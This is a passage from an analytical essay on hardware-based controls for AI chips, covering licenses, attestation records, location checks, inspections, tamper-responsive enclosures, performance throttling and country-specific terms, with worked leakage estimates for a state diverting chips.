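Some chips can also sign a record of the software that ran on them. A license that only switches chips on and off doesn't need these records, but a regulator could use them to make the next license conditional on evidence that earlier work followed the rules. Petrie and Aarne think this is possible without changing the hardware. However, an owner could run other software and leave it out of the records. Comparing the records with the chip's cycle count might reveal large omissions, although idle chips use cycles too. Ansari noted in April 2026 that these records did not yet cover work spread across several chips,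 which includes any large training run.

A location check can show roughly where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a random message, which the chip signs and returns. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds round trip must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a Singapore server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

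A slow answer to a location check proves little, because ordinary network delays could explain it. A fast answer proves the chip's location only if the key is still inside the chip, since an attacker who extracted it could answer from a computer in Singapore. The check also can't distinguish between two nearby buildings, or between a chip's owner and somebody renting it. And the chip has to be online, which offline licensing was designed to avoid.

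Physical inspection can show that a chip is in its registered place and that nobody has opened it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) recommends a register of chips and random visits, at least until enclosures are good enough that inspectors don't need to check for tampering. The inspectors must choose the chips themselves. If a data center has secretly sold 1,000 of its 100,000 registered chips, inspectors who ask to see 100 at random have a 63% chance of picking at least one that is missing, and a 95% chance over three such visits.

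An owner could claim that missing chips had broken down. If 5% of the chips fail every year, 5,000 could leave as scrap, more than the 4,300 needed for a 90-day run of 10^25 operations. Aarne and Petrie therefore want owners to send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. They also suggest that chips record when they were switched off, so that owners would have to explain any gap long enough for someone to alter the chip. Sealed cameras could record the racks between visits.

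None of this reveals a data center that its owner never declared. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that as violations require less computing, an international agreement would fail first at finding hidden chips. The paper cites a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which researchers had traced 15.7 million to their owners. Some of the rest belong to smaller known companies, but hundreds of thousands, and possibly millions, have no known owner.

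Satellites can reliably find data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A hidden site just below that size could finish a 10^25 FLOP training run in about 39 days.

An operating license helps with hidden sites because a chip with a working license check stops running without a valid license, even if nobody finds it. Inspections can find chips with broken checks at declared sites. The main gap is chips that somebody has both altered and hidden. Older chips that never had a license check are also a problem, and they probably account for many of the untraced chips.

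### When inspectors can look and when they can't

Like CNAS, Petrie and Aarne think tamper-evident enclosures are enough where inspectors can visit and the regulator doesn't need to stop misuse immediately. They could be faster to develop because they probably don't need a battery or a way to destroy the chip. Some seals that inspectors used during the Cold War were apparently breakable, but breaking thousands of them in a data center without leaving a trace would be much harder than breaking one.

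Inspectors have to see the evidence before the harm is done. If they make surprise visits at random times, averaging one a month, there is a 95% chance that at least one falls within a given 90-day training run. An owner who needed 43,000 altered chips for that run could hardly keep all of them out of the inspectors' sample, but someone would still have to switch the altered chips off.

Ansari uses nuclear inspections as his model for AI treaties but lists weaknesses in the comparison. Border detectors can find nuclear material because it is radioactive, but AI chips give off no such signal. Nuclear inspections also require a government's consent.

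Once a government expels the inspectors, nobody can check the chip for tampering, so the chip needs an enclosure that disables it when someone opens it. Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to do this. One is to store a charge in capacitors and release it into the chip, which a manufacturer could add to existing designs. Another is to scatter many thousands of antifuses (tiny links that a high voltage permanently closes) through the chip, but the manufacturer has to build these in from the start. Either way, the sensors that detect tampering need a battery, because otherwise an attacker could cut the power before opening the enclosure.

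A design without a battery would use the enclosure's electrical properties to generate the key that decrypts the chip's firmware, so cutting the enclosure would destroy the key. But an attacker who obtained one decrypted copy of the firmware, perhaps from an employee of the manufacturer, could use it on every chip.

Even imperfect protection would slow a state down after the inspectors left. Suppose a state holds 100,000 chips with 14-day reserves and can free 1,000 chips a week, as in the earlier example with a thousand technicians. The reserves allow 3.6 × 10^25 operations. After that, if the state added chips to a run as it freed them, it would need about 33 weeks to do another 10^26 operations.

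A regulator has to choose how to protect a chip before the sale, when it can't know whether the buyer's government will still admit inspectors in three years. Tamper evidence is therefore a reasonable choice for a country with a long record of accepting inspections, but risky for one that has only just agreed to them.

### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

Many commercial products lose some functions when a license expires, and Nvidia's virtual GPU software slows down before it stops. Ansari describes a similar RAND proposal for AI chips, in which an unlicensed chip would fall back to 1% of its normal performance. He compares it to Intel On Demand, which charges customers to turn on features of a processor they already own.

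In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) worked out how a chip could slow itself. They simulated an Nvidia A100, an older data-center chip, and restricted parts of its memory system while it ran typical language-model calculations. Cutting one resource to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80%. They consider a full shutdown too drastic because it also stops harmless work and creates a single point of failure.

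Slowing a chip is mainly meant for cases where an AI system misbehaves but the chip's owner may be honest. It gives people time to investigate and lets other work continue. An unlicensed buyer, however, can make up for the lost speed by waiting longer or collecting more chips. If 100,000 chips keep a fifth of their speed, they do as much work as 20,000 full-speed chips and can finish a 10^26-operation training run in about 193 days. At that speed, a chip leaks as much computation in 35 days as a full-speed chip does in a seven-day grace period, and it continues to leak indefinitely.

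At 1% speed, the same 100,000 chips would need more than ten years to finish the run, longer than they would be worth running. But a million chips at 1% speed could finish it in 13 months. Stopping the chips completely would prevent this, however many the buyer has.

Slowdowns also affect some tasks more than others. In Ma and Forzani's simulations, longer delays in the chip's shared on-chip memory cut the speed of writing an answer by 80% but hardly affected the speed of reading a prompt. Shrinking that memory mainly slowed prompt reading instead. An owner could therefore choose work that a given restriction barely slows. Combining several restrictions might close this gap, but the simulations covered only running models, and training could respond differently.

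The commercial practice is still useful for one purpose, giving owners time to save their work. One day at a fifth of normal speed before the chips stop would be enough, and 100,000 diverted chips would gain only 5 × 10^23 operations. After that, there is little reason to leave any computing power available, because a chip doesn't need it to accept a new license.

### Different terms for different countries

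A regulator could give long allowances to owners in an allied country that admits inspectors and short ones to owners elsewhere, much as Cisco relaxes its reporting terms for customers it trusts. Data centers in the allied country would have more protection against outages and less paperwork, and the regulator could concentrate on buyers it knew less about.

But chips can be moved between countries. Suppose chips in an allied country have permission to run for 90 days and chips elsewhere for seven. If a broker ships 43,000 of the ally's chips to a prohibited buyer, the buyer can complete a 10^26 run, while the same number of seven-day chips could do less than a tenth of that. Smugglers would look for the chips with the longest allowances, so leakage would depend largely on the most generous terms. Known smuggling cases ran through places like Singapore and Malaysia, which a regulator might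 well not have put on its strictest terms.

Issuing the allowance as one long license can reduce this risk. In Petrie's basic design, unplugging a chip to move it wipes out the rest of the current license but leaves unused ones intact. A chip with a single 90-day license would arrive with no license, while one with 13 weekly licenses would arrive with 12. But the single long license is riskier for an honest owner, who would need a replacement immediately after a power cut.

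The regulator could also require a location check whenever a chip loads a stored license, but only if the chip is online. Aarne and Petrie suggest refusing to renew the licenses of chips found away from their registered locations, which would disable them. This takes effect within a week if the allowance is seven days, but can take three months if it is 90 days. It would be safer to base longer terms on each owner's inspection record than on its country, and to keep them short enough that the regulator could tolerate losing the owner's whole fleet.

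The leakage figures in the table assume 100,000 diverted chips at 30% utilization.

| Commercial feature | Purpose | What fails against a state | Substitute | Remaining leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace period | Keeps honest customers running through an outage | A buyer can disconnect on purpose, and 180 days allows a very large training run | Allowance issued in advance, with proof that earlier licenses were used | The unused reserve: 3.6 × 10^25 operations for 14 days |
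| Self-reporting | Saves the cost and intrusion of checks | A state can lie, and a court may be unable to penalize it | Attestation, location checks and random inspections | Chips altered between visits or at hidden sites, and older chips with no check |
| Audit and back-payment | Recovers unpaid fees | No payment undoes a finished training run | Refusal of further licenses, with enclosures that disable the chip where inspectors have no access | Work done before the reserve ends, and any chips whose protection the state defeats |
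| Reduced function at expiry | Presses customers to renew without destroying their work | Many slowed chips can do the work of a few fast ones | A short slowdown for saving work, then a full stop | 5 × 10^23 operations for one day at a fifth of full speed |
| Easier terms for trusted customers | Reduces the burden on reliable buyers | Chips move from trusted owners to prohibited ones | Terms based on inspection records, with location checks where chips are online | The permission that survives the move |
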